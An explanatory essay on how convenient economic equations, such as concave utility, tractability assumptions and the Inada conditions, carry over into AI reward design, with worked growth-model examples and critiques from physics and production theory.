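# Utility assumptions borrowed from economics in the design of AI objectives

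## Why economists choose convenient equations, and what changes when an AI is trained on them

Economists and the engineers who write objectives for AI systems both use equations to represent what people want, and they share many of the same ones. These include curves on which each extra unit of a good counts for less, weighted sums of separate goals, penalties that grow with the square of an error, fixed rates for discounting the future, and formulas that turn the gap between two scores into the chance that a person picks one option over the other. Some of these reached AI from economics, others from engineering or statistics. Several became popular in economics partly because they made models solvable, and economists have criticised one another over this since the 1930s. Somebody still has to check whether an equation that is easy to solve is also a good statement of what matters.

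### Utility and reward

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers or that are better. If someone prefers tea to coffee, the function might give tea a 2 and coffee a 1. *Marginal utility* is the extra utility from one more small unit of a good, which is the slope of the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003) uses water as its example: water is extremely useful, but where it is plentiful another glass matters little, so water is cheap. When marginal utility falls as the amount grows, the utility function is *concave*, meaning that it flattens as it rises. The natural logarithm has this shape, so if utility is the logarithm of income, a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 adds 0.69 units of utility, and the next $10,000 adds only 0.41.

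The equation used to represent a relationship is its *functional form*, and the choice of form can matter more than the numbers in it. Suppose a person has ten hours to divide between tasks A and B and thinks A is twice as important. One way to write this is the weighted sum 2a + b, where a and b are the hours spent on each task. Every hour moved from B to A then adds one unit of utility, so the best plan gives all ten hours to A. Economists call an optimum at such a limit a *corner solution*. Another way to write it is 2 ln a + ln b. The first minutes spent on B then add a lot of utility, and the best plan makes the two marginal utilities equal, 2/a = 1/b, which gives A six hours and forty minutes and B three hours and twenty minutes. This is an *interior solution*, where every quantity is above zero and below its limit.

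Both equations are reasonable translations of "A matters twice as much". If the weight on A drops from 2 to 1.01, the weighted sum still gives A all ten hours, while the logarithms give a nearly even split. Interior solutions are convenient for theorists, who can find one by setting slopes equal, without checking the corners separately. The Inada conditions from growth theory, which restrict a curve's slope, help guarantee an interior solution.

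In AI, the nearest counterpart of utility is *reward*, the number that developers train a system to maximise. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For tasks with no clear score, developers often use a *reward model*, which they train on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. If raters keep choosing the shorter of two answers, the reward model will learn to give short answers higher scores. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains a second model, such as a chatbot, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this example, the chatbot would learn to be brief.

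Early theorists such as William Stanley Jevons took utility to measure happiness, but twentieth-century economists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, used it only to rank options. They required a rational person's preferences to be complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Curves of different shapes can give the same ranking. For example, x and ln x put all sums of money in the same order. The shape matters when someone averages over chances or adds up across goals, people or moments. With utility x, a certain 15 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 20, but with utility ln x, the certain 15 is better. Training an AI system usually involves both averaging and adding. Developers aim for a high average reward over many attempts, and the reward for one attempt is often a total of several parts, so a designer of rewards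 has to choose the curvature as well as the ranking.

### Assumptions that make a problem solvable

Economic models make many assumptions that nobody believes, such as that every buyer knows every price. Milton Friedman defended this practice in 1953, writing that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought Friedman had conflated different kinds of assumption. His *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981) separated *negligibility assumptions*, under which some factor has too small an effect to matter, from *domain assumptions*, which specify where the theory applies, and from *heuristic assumptions*, which simplify the development of the theory's logic.

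The same sentence can serve any of these purposes. "Assume that the government balances its budget" might mean that deficits make no noticeable difference, that the theory covers only governments without deficits, or that the economist wants to work out the easy case first and add deficits later. Uskali Mäki, another philosopher of economics, renamed the heuristic group "early-step" assumptions to emphasize that the modeller intends to relax them eventually, as the historian of economics Béatrice Cherrier explains in *The Price of Virtue* (2023).

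Sometimes, though, the modeller doesn't know how to take the later step. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, proposed replacing Musgrave's heuristic class and Mäki's early-step class with the *tractability assumption*. A problem is intractable if nobody can solve it, and an assumption makes it more tractable if it makes the problem solvable or easier to solve. Hindriks uses the term for the modeller's reason ("we need this to solve the problem") and calls the simplification itself a first-order assumption. Most later writers use the term for the simplification, meaning an assumption that someone makes because they could not solve, estimate or compute the problem without it.

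The main example in Hindriks is the measurement of productivity. In 1957 Robert Solow took the growth of output and subtracted the growth of labour and capital, weighting each by its share of costs. Whatever remained was productivity growth. But the cost shares depend on marginal cost, the cost of the latest unit produced, and statistical agencies do not report that. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so that shares of income, which the agencies do report, could stand in for shares of cost. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped this assumption. Leaving out the error term, Hall's equation is

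Δq − Δk = μ · α · (Δn − Δk) + θ

where Δq, Δk and Δn are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, α is labour's share of income, θ is productivity growth, and μ is the ratio of price to marginal cost. Solow's assumption amounts to setting μ at 1. To see what hangs on it, take some invented figures: output grows 3 points faster than capital, labour grows 2 points faster than capital, and α is 0.7. With μ at 1, productivity growth is 1.6 per cent. With μ at 1.5 it is 0.9 per cent.

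Hall still had one equation with two unknowns, and dealt with this by assuming that productivity growth was constant apart from random deviations. In 1995 Werner Roeger eliminated θ from the equation by subtracting one measure of productivity growth from another. His method did not require Solow's assumption of perfect competition in the product market or Hall's assumption of constant growth, though it kept other assumptions. On Hall's data, it gave substantially lower mark-ups. Hindriks sees this sequence as an example of progress in economics, in which each economist finds a way to drop an assumption that the previous one needed.

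The reason behind a simplification also determines how far to trust it. In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Hindriks (2006) argues that a false assumption often does no harm if the reason for making it is true. If an economist ignores a factor because its effect is tiny, and the effect really is tiny, the answer will be about right. But if the economist makes an assumption because the problem could not be solved without it, that reason can be true and the answer can still be off by half.

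### How convenience became a convention

In 1932 Joan Robinson, then a young theorist at Cambridge, wrote that economists should ask whether their assumptions are tractable and whether they correspond to the real world. The answer to both would seldom be yes, Robinson argued, because "a set of assumptions that is manageable is likely to be unreal". Robinson thought the choice depended on temperament, with the optimistic, analytical English economist taking the manageable set and the pessimistic Continental economist taking the realistic one. Robinson sided with the optimists, rather apologetically, but had begun to question that approach by the 1950s. Ronald Coase's "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) opens with Robinson's two questions and then offers a definition of the firm that Coase considered both realistic and tractable.

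Cherrier tracks what happened next partly by counting words in economics articles in the JSTOR archive. About 40 articles used "tractable", "intractable" or "tractability" in the 1930s, about 300 in the 1960s, some 800 in the 1970s and more than 1,500 in the 1980s. The literature was also growing fast, so these raw counts prove little on their own. The change in how economists used the words is better evidence. Early authors often used them to complain that real-world subjects, such as war mobilisation or the business cycle, were difficult. From the 1970s, authors increasingly used them to praise models. The phrase "analytical tractability" appeared in none of the 1960s articles but in 49 from the 1980s.

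Cherrier separates three kinds of tractability, while granting that they overlap in practice:

- *Theoretical* tractability means that someone can solve the model, ideally with pencil and paper.
- *Empirical* tractability means that someone can measure or estimate its quantities from the data available, which was Solow's difficulty.
- *Computational* tractability means that a computer can produce the answer at a bearable cost.

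Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that most applied work used linear models for technical rather than theoretical reasons, and that quadratic objectives had the advantage of producing linear decision rules. Economists already knew in principle how to handle a much wider class of objectives. Doing so, they wrote, would take no new statistical theory, "only a much higher computer bill".

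Economists adopted some mathematical forms because they were easy to work with by hand. Reinforcement learning needs a value for the reward on each attempt, but it doesn't need a formula that anyone can solve by hand. The original reason for using such a form may therefore no longer apply when it appears in an AI objective. There may be a new reason, such as keeping training stable, but that would need a separate argument.

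Economists have often kept assumptions after the reasons for them expired. Cherrier calls this a *tractability trap*, in which economists adopt an assumption as a stopgap, others build on it, and it becomes a convention that closes off questions. The representative agent, one imaginary person who stands in for everybody, made certain macroeconomic models solvable but kept them from showing how shocks affect inequality. Solow complained in 1986 that macroeconomists had assumed for a century that markets clear, and that convenient habits of thought take time to change. In 2012, Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez discussed a well-known model which implies that the best tax rate on capital is zero. They thought this result was unrealistic and attributed its survival to the lack of a tractable alternative.

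### Silly assumptions and their price

In *How I Work*, Paul Krugman (1993) defends convenient assumptions by describing how he built a theory of international trade around economies of scale, the fall in unit costs as production grows. Critics of standard trade theory had pointed to the importance of economies of scale for decades, but trade theorists had ignored them because they seemed too hard to model. To include them, Krugman borrowed a model of competition from Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz and accepted assumptions that looked absurd, including an endless range of goods with identical production costs, all entering people's utility in the same way. The resulting models were almost trivially simple, which Krugman considers a virtue because they let economists tell persuasive stories about trade that the standard model could not accommodate. "We just don't see what we can't formalize,"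 he writes, and he thinks a silly assumption is worth making if it opens up a neglected subject. He considers familiar assumptions silly too, but economists have made them "so often that they come to seem natural".

Others criticised the same habits. James Tobin complained in 1986 that macroeconomists insisted on deriving everything from individual choice, then simplified the individual to keep the analysis tractable, using standard forms for utility and equations that were linear or log-linear by convention. Richard Lipsey, reviewing the legacy of the Dixit-Stiglitz model in 2001, wrote that "elegant error is often preferred to messy truth". Lipsey had an interest in the matter, because he and Curtis Eaton had proposed a less aggregated rival model that won less recognition. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had argued in 1974 that economists gave up a great deal for tractability. Models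 of maximising firms in equilibrium left out the variety among firms, so economists could not use them to analyse properly who gains and who loses from technological change. Nelson and Winter preferred computer simulation, which let them study models they could not solve by hand. Stiglitz thought simulations were more ambiguous than direct analysis.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Economists found the Dixit-Stiglitz model useful for studying trade, growth and the location of industry, but it does not cover strategic behaviour such as price discrimination. Krugman's defence, however, depends on what the models are for. He writes that economic models are "metaphors, not truth", and a reader who knows that can take the insight and discard the silliness.

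### Trying a different convenient assumption

Economists can test whether a result depends on a convenient assumption by replacing that assumption with another, equally convenient and equally false, and checking whether the result still holds. Philosophers call this *robustness analysis*. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that much of theoretical economics consists of it, even when no single economist sets out to do it. They distinguish a model's *substantial* assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest, from *Galilean* assumptions, which remove outside disturbances, and from tractability assumptions. If a result holds under several different sets of tractability assumptions, it is less likely to be an artefact of any of them.

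One example is Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. It used a constant-elasticity utility function, in which the ease of substituting one product for another never changes, and "iceberg" transport costs, in which a fraction of every shipment melts away in transit. Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues later rebuilt the model with a quadratic utility function and linear transport costs. In the rebuilt model, industry still clusters when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap, which was Krugman's main result. But some of the more striking details disappear, such as the possibility that a temporary shock can permanently change where industry settles.

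Critics object that false models may agree only because they share a false assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness cannot replace evidence. They claim only that someone who already has some confidence in the core mechanism gains a little more on learning that the result does not depend on the assumptions made for convenience.

Chiara Lisciandra has raised a more practical doubt about whether anyone can change a tractability assumption on its own. *Model robustness in economics* (O'Loughlin, 2022) summarises the challenge: replacing such an assumption may alter the model's main mathematical structure, and then the economist is no longer testing the same model. Lisciandra's own example is iceberg costs, which fit together with economies of scale, imperfect competition and constant elasticity. It seems impossible to remove them and keep the rest intact. Ottaviano's version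 gives this some support, since it changed the utility function and the transport costs together.

Comparing different false assumptions helps only when no single replacement for the original is clearly the best, as is often true of the functional form of a utility curve. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, points to Newton, who calculated each planet's orbit as though no other planet existed because the mathematics for several did not exist yet. That assumption has an obvious replacement, so no comparison is needed, and it makes sense to include the other planets once the mathematics is available.

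### When the equation becomes the goal

Suppose an economist assumes that households get utility ln f + ln h from food f and housing h. The equation implies that every household, rich or poor, divides its spending between the two in the same proportions. Real households spend a smaller share on food as they grow richer, so budget surveys contradict the prediction, and the economist can try another form. Now suppose a developer uses the same expression as the reward for an AI system that manages a household's money. If training works, the system will divide the spending in fixed proportions whatever the household's income. A survey of that spending would not expose the error, because the system learned its behaviour from the formula. Krugman's reader can discard the silly part of a metaphor, but training rewards the system for following the whole formula, including the part that is wrong.

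The contrast is not perfectly sharp. Training is imperfect, and a system may learn something other than what its reward specifies. Economists also use utility functions to give advice, as with the zero tax on capital, so their convenient equations can affect policy too, although a legislature can reject odd advice. Even a purely descriptive theory can affect conduct: the Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that people who study theories of self-interested behaviour become more self-interested. For AI, the most important complication is probably the reward model, which starts as a description because it predicts what human raters will prefer. RLHF then makes its score the target, so a mistake about the raters becomes part of what the chatbot is trained to achieve.

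The same equation can express a moral judgment, describe behavior, or simply be convenient to work with. Take a utility function in which an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. As a *normative claim*, about what is good or what someone ought to choose, it means that a dollar does more good in poorer hands, and it needs moral reasons behind it. As a *descriptive claim*, about how people in fact behave, it might mean that the rich will give up more money to avoid an hour's work, which evidence could refute. Or an economist may have chosen it only because a concave curve has a single peak that is easy to find, without claiming anything about dollars. Most economists think they can separate facts from values reasonably well, though the Stanford Encyclopedia lists several grounds for doubt, including that much of economics rests on a theory of how people *ought* to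 reason.

Four questions bring this out for any particular form:

1. Why did people adopt it?
2. By what route did it reach AI?
3. What behaviour does it produce there?
4. Would anyone defend that behaviour if the mathematics did not need it?

How an equation reached AI design matters because people can adopt it without learning the objections to it. An engineer who found squared error in a control textbook may never have encountered economists' criticisms of it, and may also have had a good engineering reason for using it that those criticisms do not address.

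The last question has no standard answer, even for a single equation. Maximizing the weighted sum 2a + b put all ten hours into task A. If A and B are two ways of producing the same medicine and A yields twice as much per hour, that allocation is right, and an equation that required some of each would waste hours. But if A is writing software and B is checking it for security holes, hardly anyone would defend spending no time on B.

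## The Inada conditions in growth theory

The Inada conditions are requirements on the slope of a curve. Economists first applied them to *production functions*, equations that give output from inputs such as labour and capital (machines, buildings, tools). Let f(k) be output per worker in an economy where each worker has k units of capital. The conditions are:

- f′(k) > 0, so more capital always adds some output
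- f″(k) < 0, so each extra unit adds less than the one before
- f′(k) → ∞ as k → 0, so the first sliver of capital is enormously productive
- f′(k) → 0 as k → ∞, so extra capital eventually adds almost nothing

Some authors add f(0) = 0, meaning that workers without capital produce nothing. The cube root of k satisfies all of these conditions. Its slope is 0.33 when k is 1, 33 when k is a thousandth and about 3,300 when k is a millionth, and it rises without limit as k approaches zero.

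Hardly anyone objects to the first two conditions, which describe ordinary diminishing returns. Critics dispute the last two, which concern the far ends of the curve, where nobody has ever observed an economy. The logarithms in the earlier example of ten working hours had the same infinite slope at zero, so the best plan always gave each task some time.

### A model economy with and without the infinite slope

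The growth model that Solow set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* in 1956 is the easiest place to see what the third condition does. Households save a fixed share s of output, and their savings become new capital. Meanwhile the workforce grows at rate n, which spreads the capital over more workers. In the usual textbook version, capital also wears out at rate δ. Capital per worker then changes according to

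dk/dt = s·f(k) − (n + δ)·k

A *steady state* is a value of k at which the two terms are equal, so that capital per worker stays constant. If f(0) = 0, zero capital is always a steady state, because an economy that produces nothing has nothing to save. Growth theorists want to know whether there is also a steady state with positive capital.

Suppose s is 0.2 and n + δ is 0.25, and compare two production functions. One is k/(1 + k), which has a slope of 1 at zero and meets every condition except the third. The other is the cube root of k.

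| Capital per worker | Saving needed to keep it constant | Saving if output is k/(1 + k) | Saving if output is the cube root of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0431 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| 0.716 | 0.179 | 0.083 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.133 | 0.252 |

With k/(1 + k), saving at every positive level of capital is less than the 0.25k needed to keep capital per worker constant. A positive steady state would require 0.2/(1 + k) = 0.25, which gives k = −0.2, but capital can't be negative. The only steady state is therefore zero, and the economy shrinks towards it from any starting point. With the cube root, 0.2k^(1/3) = 0.25k gives k^(2/3) = 0.8, so there is a positive steady state at k of about 0.72. Capital per worker grows below that level and falls above it.

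A diagram in Solow's 1956 paper includes two economies that never settle at a positive steady state. In the first, a curve of the form r/(1 + r), where r is capital per worker, lies entirely below the line of required investment, so income per head declines for ever. In the second, the curve lies entirely above the line, so capital per worker grows without limit. The third Inada condition rules out the first economy, and the fourth rules out the second. Greiner's encyclopedia entry, *Inada Conditions*, explains that under these conditions the economy has exactly one positive steady state and moves towards it from either side.

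This holds for any saving rate above zero, but the interior solution can be very close to the corner. If households in the cube-root economy saved only a thousandth of their output, the steady state would still be positive, but capital per worker would be about 0.00025 and output would be 7 per cent of what it was before.

A reasonably productive economy doesn't need the infinite slope at zero to reach a positive steady state either. It only needs s·f′(0) to be greater than n + δ. If output were 10k/(1 + k), the slope at zero would be 10, and with s/(n + δ) = 0.8 the economy would settle at k = 7.

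### Two industries and the question of stability

The conditions take their name from Ken-Ichi Inada's work on a two-sector version of Solow's growth model. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa split Solow's economy into two industries, one producing consumer goods and the other capital goods, with each using both labour and capital. *The Uzawa Two-Sector Growth Model*, on the history of economic thought site HET Website, compares this to using labour and tractors to make corn and more tractors. Inada's comment on the model appeared in 1963, alongside a second paper by Uzawa. The bibliography of *Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike* (Spear and Young, 2013) also lists a version that Inada issued as a Stanford technical report in 1962.

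Theorists wanted to know whether such an economy has a path of steady growth, whether there is only one, and whether the economy would approach it. With two industries, they first had to establish whether, given the current capital and labour, there is only one ratio of wages to profits at which firms employ all of both. If there are several, the model does not determine how much new capital the economy will produce, so it can't predict the growth path.

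Uzawa's 1961 solution assumed that workers spend all their wages, capitalists save all their profits, and the consumer-goods industry uses more capital per worker than the capital-goods industry. HET Website's *Two-Sector Growth* explains why the last assumption helps. When wages rise relative to profits, both industries use more capital per worker, but the price of capital goods and the sizes of the two industries also change. If the capital-goods industry is the more capital-intensive one, these other changes can outweigh the first, and the economy as a whole ends up using more of the input that has become relatively expensive. The same stock of capital is then compatible with several ratios of wages to profits.

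Solow found it paradoxical that stability should depend on "such a casual property of the technology", and also objected to the assumption about saving. In 1963 Uzawa assumed instead that people save the same share of wages as of profits. This guaranteed a unique ratio of wages to profits at each moment, but still allowed several steady states. According to the HET Website, Inada's 1963 paper included an economy that never settles, because capital per worker climbs to an upper limit, suddenly starts to fall, reaches a lower limit and climbs again.

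The slope conditions do not solve these problems. Burmeister, in *The Existence of Golden Ages and Stability in the Two-Sector Model* (1967), assumed them for both industries and still concluded that the model could be unstable and could have several equilibria. They do help with existence. Uzawa, in the technical report *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* (1963), used the same conditions to show that each industry has exactly one best ratio of capital to labour for any given ratio of wages to the rental price of capital, and to justify treating capital and labour as fully employed.

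In 1965, Frank Hahn complained about "terrible assumptions" in two-sector growth models. He was referring to the assumptions needed to make the equilibrium at each moment unique, which he considered crucial, and he called all of them terrible. HET Website, which reproduces the passage, takes these to be the capital-intensity condition and the assumptions about saving that went with it. The Inada conditions belong to what Hahn calls the rest of the story, which is about ensuring a steady state with positive wages and profits. His remark therefore isn't evidence against the Inada conditions, though he wasn't defending them.

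### "To avoid a discussion of corner solutions"

In a footnote, Burmeister gave an unusually frank reason for assuming the conditions: "To avoid a discussion of corner solutions". Another footnote describes what that discussion would have covered. If the slope at zero in the capital-goods industry is finite and smaller than population growth plus depreciation, the most capital the economy can sustain is zero, "and we have no problem to consider!" Such an economy would shrink however much it saved. The economy in the third column of the table has a slope at zero of 1, which is high enough that it shrinks only because households save too little. If they saved all their output, it could sustain 3 units of capital per worker.

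Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti (2007) write in *Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions* that economists use the Inada conditions so extensively because they guarantee that people consume part of output and save the rest. Irmen and Maußner (2017) write in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function* that economists justify the conditions mainly by their analytical convenience. They add that Inada gave no economic justification and simply called the requirements "derivative conditions".

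Later economists seem to have adopted the Inada conditions mainly to secure interior solutions. It is a plausible guess that Inada had the same aim, though his motive is harder to establish from a label. Uzawa's use of the conditions fits this explanation only loosely, since he also wanted each industry's choice of technique to be well defined at any wage.

Burmeister also remarks that the analysis can easily be modified to cover corner solutions by replacing some equations with inequalities, so he could have done without the Inada conditions and used them to save space. Solow, by contrast, assumed perfect competition in measuring productivity to get a number that nobody could otherwise observe. In Musgrave's terms, the Inada conditions are closer to a domain assumption, because they limit the theory to economies that can sustain some capital.

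In growth theory, though, the corner is an important case to leave out, because it represents an economy that cannot maintain its machines. People might use a theory of growth to ask whether a poor country is in that position. Assuming that the marginal product of capital is infinite at zero capital settles the question in advance, since it implies that any positive saving rate is enough to maintain some capital.

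### Objections from physics and from production theory

In the 1970s, economists worried about exhaustible resources added a raw material, R, to the production function as a third input and kept the Inada conditions or something close to them. Solow showed in 1974 that, under such assumptions, an economy could keep consumption constant forever while depending on a finite stock of an essential resource.

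Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, objects that this can conflict with the conservation of mass. The proof is short. Whatever material enters a production process has to leave it, either in the product or in the waste. Let F be the mass of the product and W the mass of the waste, and let ρ and µ be the fractions of each that consist of the material. Then

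R = ρF + µW

The waste cannot be negative, so ρF is at most R, and output per unit of material, F/R, is at most 1/ρ. Each additional unit of material must also end up in the product or the waste, so the marginal product is at most 1/ρ too. If a kilogram of some good requires 100 grams of the material, ρ is one tenth, so a kilogram of material can yield at most 10 kilograms of the good, and the slope at zero is at most 10.

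Manufacturers can often switch materials, so Baumgärtner also considers an economy in which many raw materials go into many intermediate goods, which go into a single final good. He places no limits on substitution. The ceiling still applies to every material that the final good contains, and a physical good must contain at least one. The ceiling need not apply to a catalyst, which helps to make a product without becoming part of it. The proof doesn't cover an economy whose final good is a service.

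The proof also measures output by mass, whereas national income is measured in money. A kilogram of microchips is worth far more than a kilogram of nails, so the value of output from each kilogram of material can keep rising after the mass of that output has reached its limit. Baumgärtner says that optimists and pessimists about growth probably disagree about which materials the final good must contain, in what proportions, and how these will change.

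A ceiling does not matter in the Solow example, where a slope of 10 at zero was ample, but in the resource model it can make constant consumption impossible. Suppose the economy has a million tonnes of an essential material, cannot recycle it, and needs 100 grams for each kilogram of output. It can then produce only ten million tonnes in total, so it cannot produce the same positive amount every year forever. Solow begins his 1956 paper by calling an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and says that crucial assumptions ought to be reasonably realistic. If output means physical goods, unlimited productivity of materials is crucial in this sense to the result about constant consumption.

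A second objection comes from within economics. Färe and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, show that the conditions conflict with a law of diminishing returns that Ronald Shephard stated formally in 1970. The phrase usually means that each extra unit of an input adds less output, which the Inada conditions include. Shephard's law is stronger. An input is *essential* if nothing can be produced without it, and *limitational* if a fixed amount of it limits output, however much of everything else is available. Shephard's law states that an input is essential exactly when it is limitational. Under this law, if a farm can grow nothing without labour, then a single labourer can grow only so much, however many tractors there are.

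Färe and Primont show that the Inada conditions can make labour essential without making it limitational. Labour is essential if the marginal product of capital approaches zero as capital grows. But if the marginal product of labour approaches infinity as labour approaches zero, labour is not limitational, and one labourer with enough tractors can grow any amount. Assuming both conditions therefore contradicts Shephard.

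Shephard's law assumes that no level of output can be produced efficiently with unlimited quantities of an input. The most popular production function in growth theory, the *Cobb-Douglas* function, violates this assumption. It multiplies powers of capital and labour, as in K^α·L^(1−α). (The cube root of k is the Cobb-Douglas function per worker with α equal to one third.) If output equals √(K·L), a hundred workers with a hundred machines produce 100 units. So does one worker with 10,000 machines, or a hundredth of a worker with a million. In each case removing a machine would reduce output, so none is redundant. Shephard thought it "an obvious physical fact" that production cannot work this way, and considered the Cobb-Douglas function invalid over part of its range. Färe and Primont conclude that economists have to choose, without taking a side themselves, though they hope that further research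 might soften the conflict.

The third objection concerns how easily capital can replace labour. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to profits. Constant-elasticity (CES) production functions keep this number fixed. Irmen and Maußner show that the only CES function that meets all the Inada conditions is the Cobb-Douglas function, whose elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the slope at zero capital is finite, and if it is above 1, the slope does not approach zero as capital grows. The earlier example, with output k/(1 + k), is an ordinary CES economy with an elasticity of one half.

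In *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, Barelli and Pessôa (2003) extended the point to functions whose elasticity varies. They showed that on each interval, any smooth, strictly concave production function lies between two CES functions, and concluded that a function meeting the Inada conditions must behave like a Cobb-Douglas function at the extremes. *Some properties of a production function* (2026) credits them with the first attempt to work out what the conditions imply at those extremes.

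Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, found and repaired a mistake in an intermediate step. They also corrected the interpretation. The elasticity of substitution must approach 1, but a function can meet this condition without being asymptotically Cobb-Douglas. For example, a function that behaves like k^(1/3)·ln k for large k has an elasticity of substitution that tends to 1, but it eventually outgrows every multiple of k^(1/3).

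Even in the corrected form, this is a substantial assumption about how readily machines replace workers when there are almost no machines or almost no workers. Anyone who adopts the conditions to avoid dealing with corner solutions also makes that assumption. The conditions don't restrict the elasticity of substitution between those extremes, where data exist.

### Can the conditions be derived from something more plausible?

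The usual defence starts from the fact that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an interior steady state, as Baumgärtner also accepts. A result that holds with an infinite slope will often hold with a steep but finite one, and then the false assumption does little harm. An economist can check this case by case, as with 10k/(1 + k).

A more ambitious defence derives the conditions from assumptions that sound less strange. Harald Dyckhoff showed in 1983, by Baumgärtner's account, that they follow from other basic properties of the standard production function. Irmen and Maußner later gave a short derivation for capital and labour. They start with positive, diminishing marginal products and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), and add two premises:

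- Both inputs are essential.
- An unlimited quantity of either input gives unlimited output, even if the quantity of the other is fixed.

Suppose labour is essential. If labour shrinks to zero while capital stays fixed, output goes to zero, and so does output per unit of capital. With constant returns to scale, output per unit of capital depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, so it must also go to zero when capital grows without limit and labour stays fixed. The marginal product of capital is lower than the average product, so it goes to zero too, which is the fourth Inada condition.

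The third condition follows from holding capital fixed while labour grows without limit. By the second premise, output also grows without limit, and so does output per unit of capital. The average product of capital therefore becomes infinite as capital per worker approaches zero. Because capital is essential, the curve starts at the origin, and a concave curve that starts there with an infinite average product must also have an infinite slope there. The same reasoning works with the inputs swapped.

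With two inputs, the slope conditions also imply the premises, so the two are equivalent. With three or more inputs, the premises still imply the conditions, but not the reverse. Irmen and Maußner give an example with three inputs that satisfies all six slope conditions even though production is possible without the third input. They suggest defining the standard production function by the premises and dropping the Inada conditions from the definition.

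The derivation clarifies what the conditions amount to, but it shifts the disagreement to the premises without settling it. It is easy to believe that nothing gets made without workers, but much harder to believe that a single machine could produce any amount given enough workers, which is what the critics deny. Under Shephard's law, an essential input limits output. Baumgärtner's equation implies that a kilogram of material cannot end up in eleven kilograms of a good that is one tenth material. Anyone who accepts either will reject the second premise for the inputs it covers. The more modest defence, that a steep slope usually has the same effect as an infinite one, seems stronger.

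### From production to utility

Inada conditions on production do not stop people from choosing a corner, such as consuming nothing. In a 1963 report, Uzawa studies how a planner in a poor country should divide effort between consumer goods and capital goods to maximise the discounted sum of consumption per head. Both industries satisfy the Inada conditions, but a plain sum of consumption counts each unit the same whether people are starving or comfortable. Uzawa first solves the case with no minimum level of consumption, and finds that a country with little capital should make only capital goods, and consume nothing, until its capital reaches a critical level. Uzawa then adds a minimum that people need to live on, and the planner of a poor country gives them exactly that much until the critical level is reached.

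Economists can also prevent this by applying the Inada conditions to the planner's utility function, which make the marginal utility of consumption infinite at zero. Aliprantis and colleagues prove that this works in a model with a single good. Each period the planner divides output between consumption and capital for the next period, and both the production function and the utility function satisfy the conditions. Consuming nothing is never best, because the first unit consumed would have infinite marginal utility, while the last unit saved has only finite value. Saving nothing is never best either, because it would leave the next period with no output and so no consumption.

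An infinite slope in a production function is a descriptive claim about technology, so Baumgärtner could compare it with a law of physics, the conservation of mass. The same condition on a utility function concerns what people want, or what a planner ought to want, and the conservation of mass has no bearing on it.

The commonest utility functions with an infinite slope at zero belong to a family called *constant relative risk aversion*, or CRRA. For consumption c and a curvature parameter γ greater than zero,

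u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(c) = ln c if γ = 1

Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves marginal utility if γ is 1 and quarters it if γ is 2. Relative risk aversion, defined as −c·u″(c)/u′(c), equals γ at every level of consumption, so someone's attitude to gambling with a given proportion of their consumption does not depend on how rich they are. If γ is 1, an even chance of doubling or halving consumption is exactly as good as keeping it unchanged, whether a person lives on $10,000 a year or $1 million.

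Every function in the family has an infinite slope at zero, and the slope falls towards zero as consumption grows. They differ in how low utility itself can go:

| γ | Utility function | Slope at zero | Utility at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√c | infinite | 0 |
| 1 | ln c | infinite | minus infinity |
| 2 | −1/c | infinite | minus infinity |

Utility can fall infinitely steeply as consumption approaches zero and still fall by only a finite amount, because the steep part of the curve can be too short. People often confuse these two properties. With the square root of c, cutting consumption from 1 to 0.01 lowers utility by 0.9. The next hundredfold cut lowers it by 0.09 and the one after that by 0.009, so losing everything lowers it by exactly 1. With the logarithm, every hundredfold cut lowers utility by 4.6, however little is left, so the total loss has no limit. In the CRRA family,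 the loss is finite when γ is below 1 and infinite when γ is 1 or more.

If a concave utility function falls to minus infinity at zero, its slope there must be infinite. The converse is false, because a function can have an infinite slope at zero and still be bounded both below and above. Aliprantis and colleagues assume utility of this sort, with u(0) = 0 and an upper limit. One example is √c/(1 + √c), which always lies between 0 and 1.

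When something is divided up without risk, the infinite slope at zero is enough to ensure that every use gets a share. If the person with ten hours to split between tasks A and B maximises 2√a + √b, the best plan gives A eight hours and B two. The logarithms gave a more even split, but each task gets some time in both cases.

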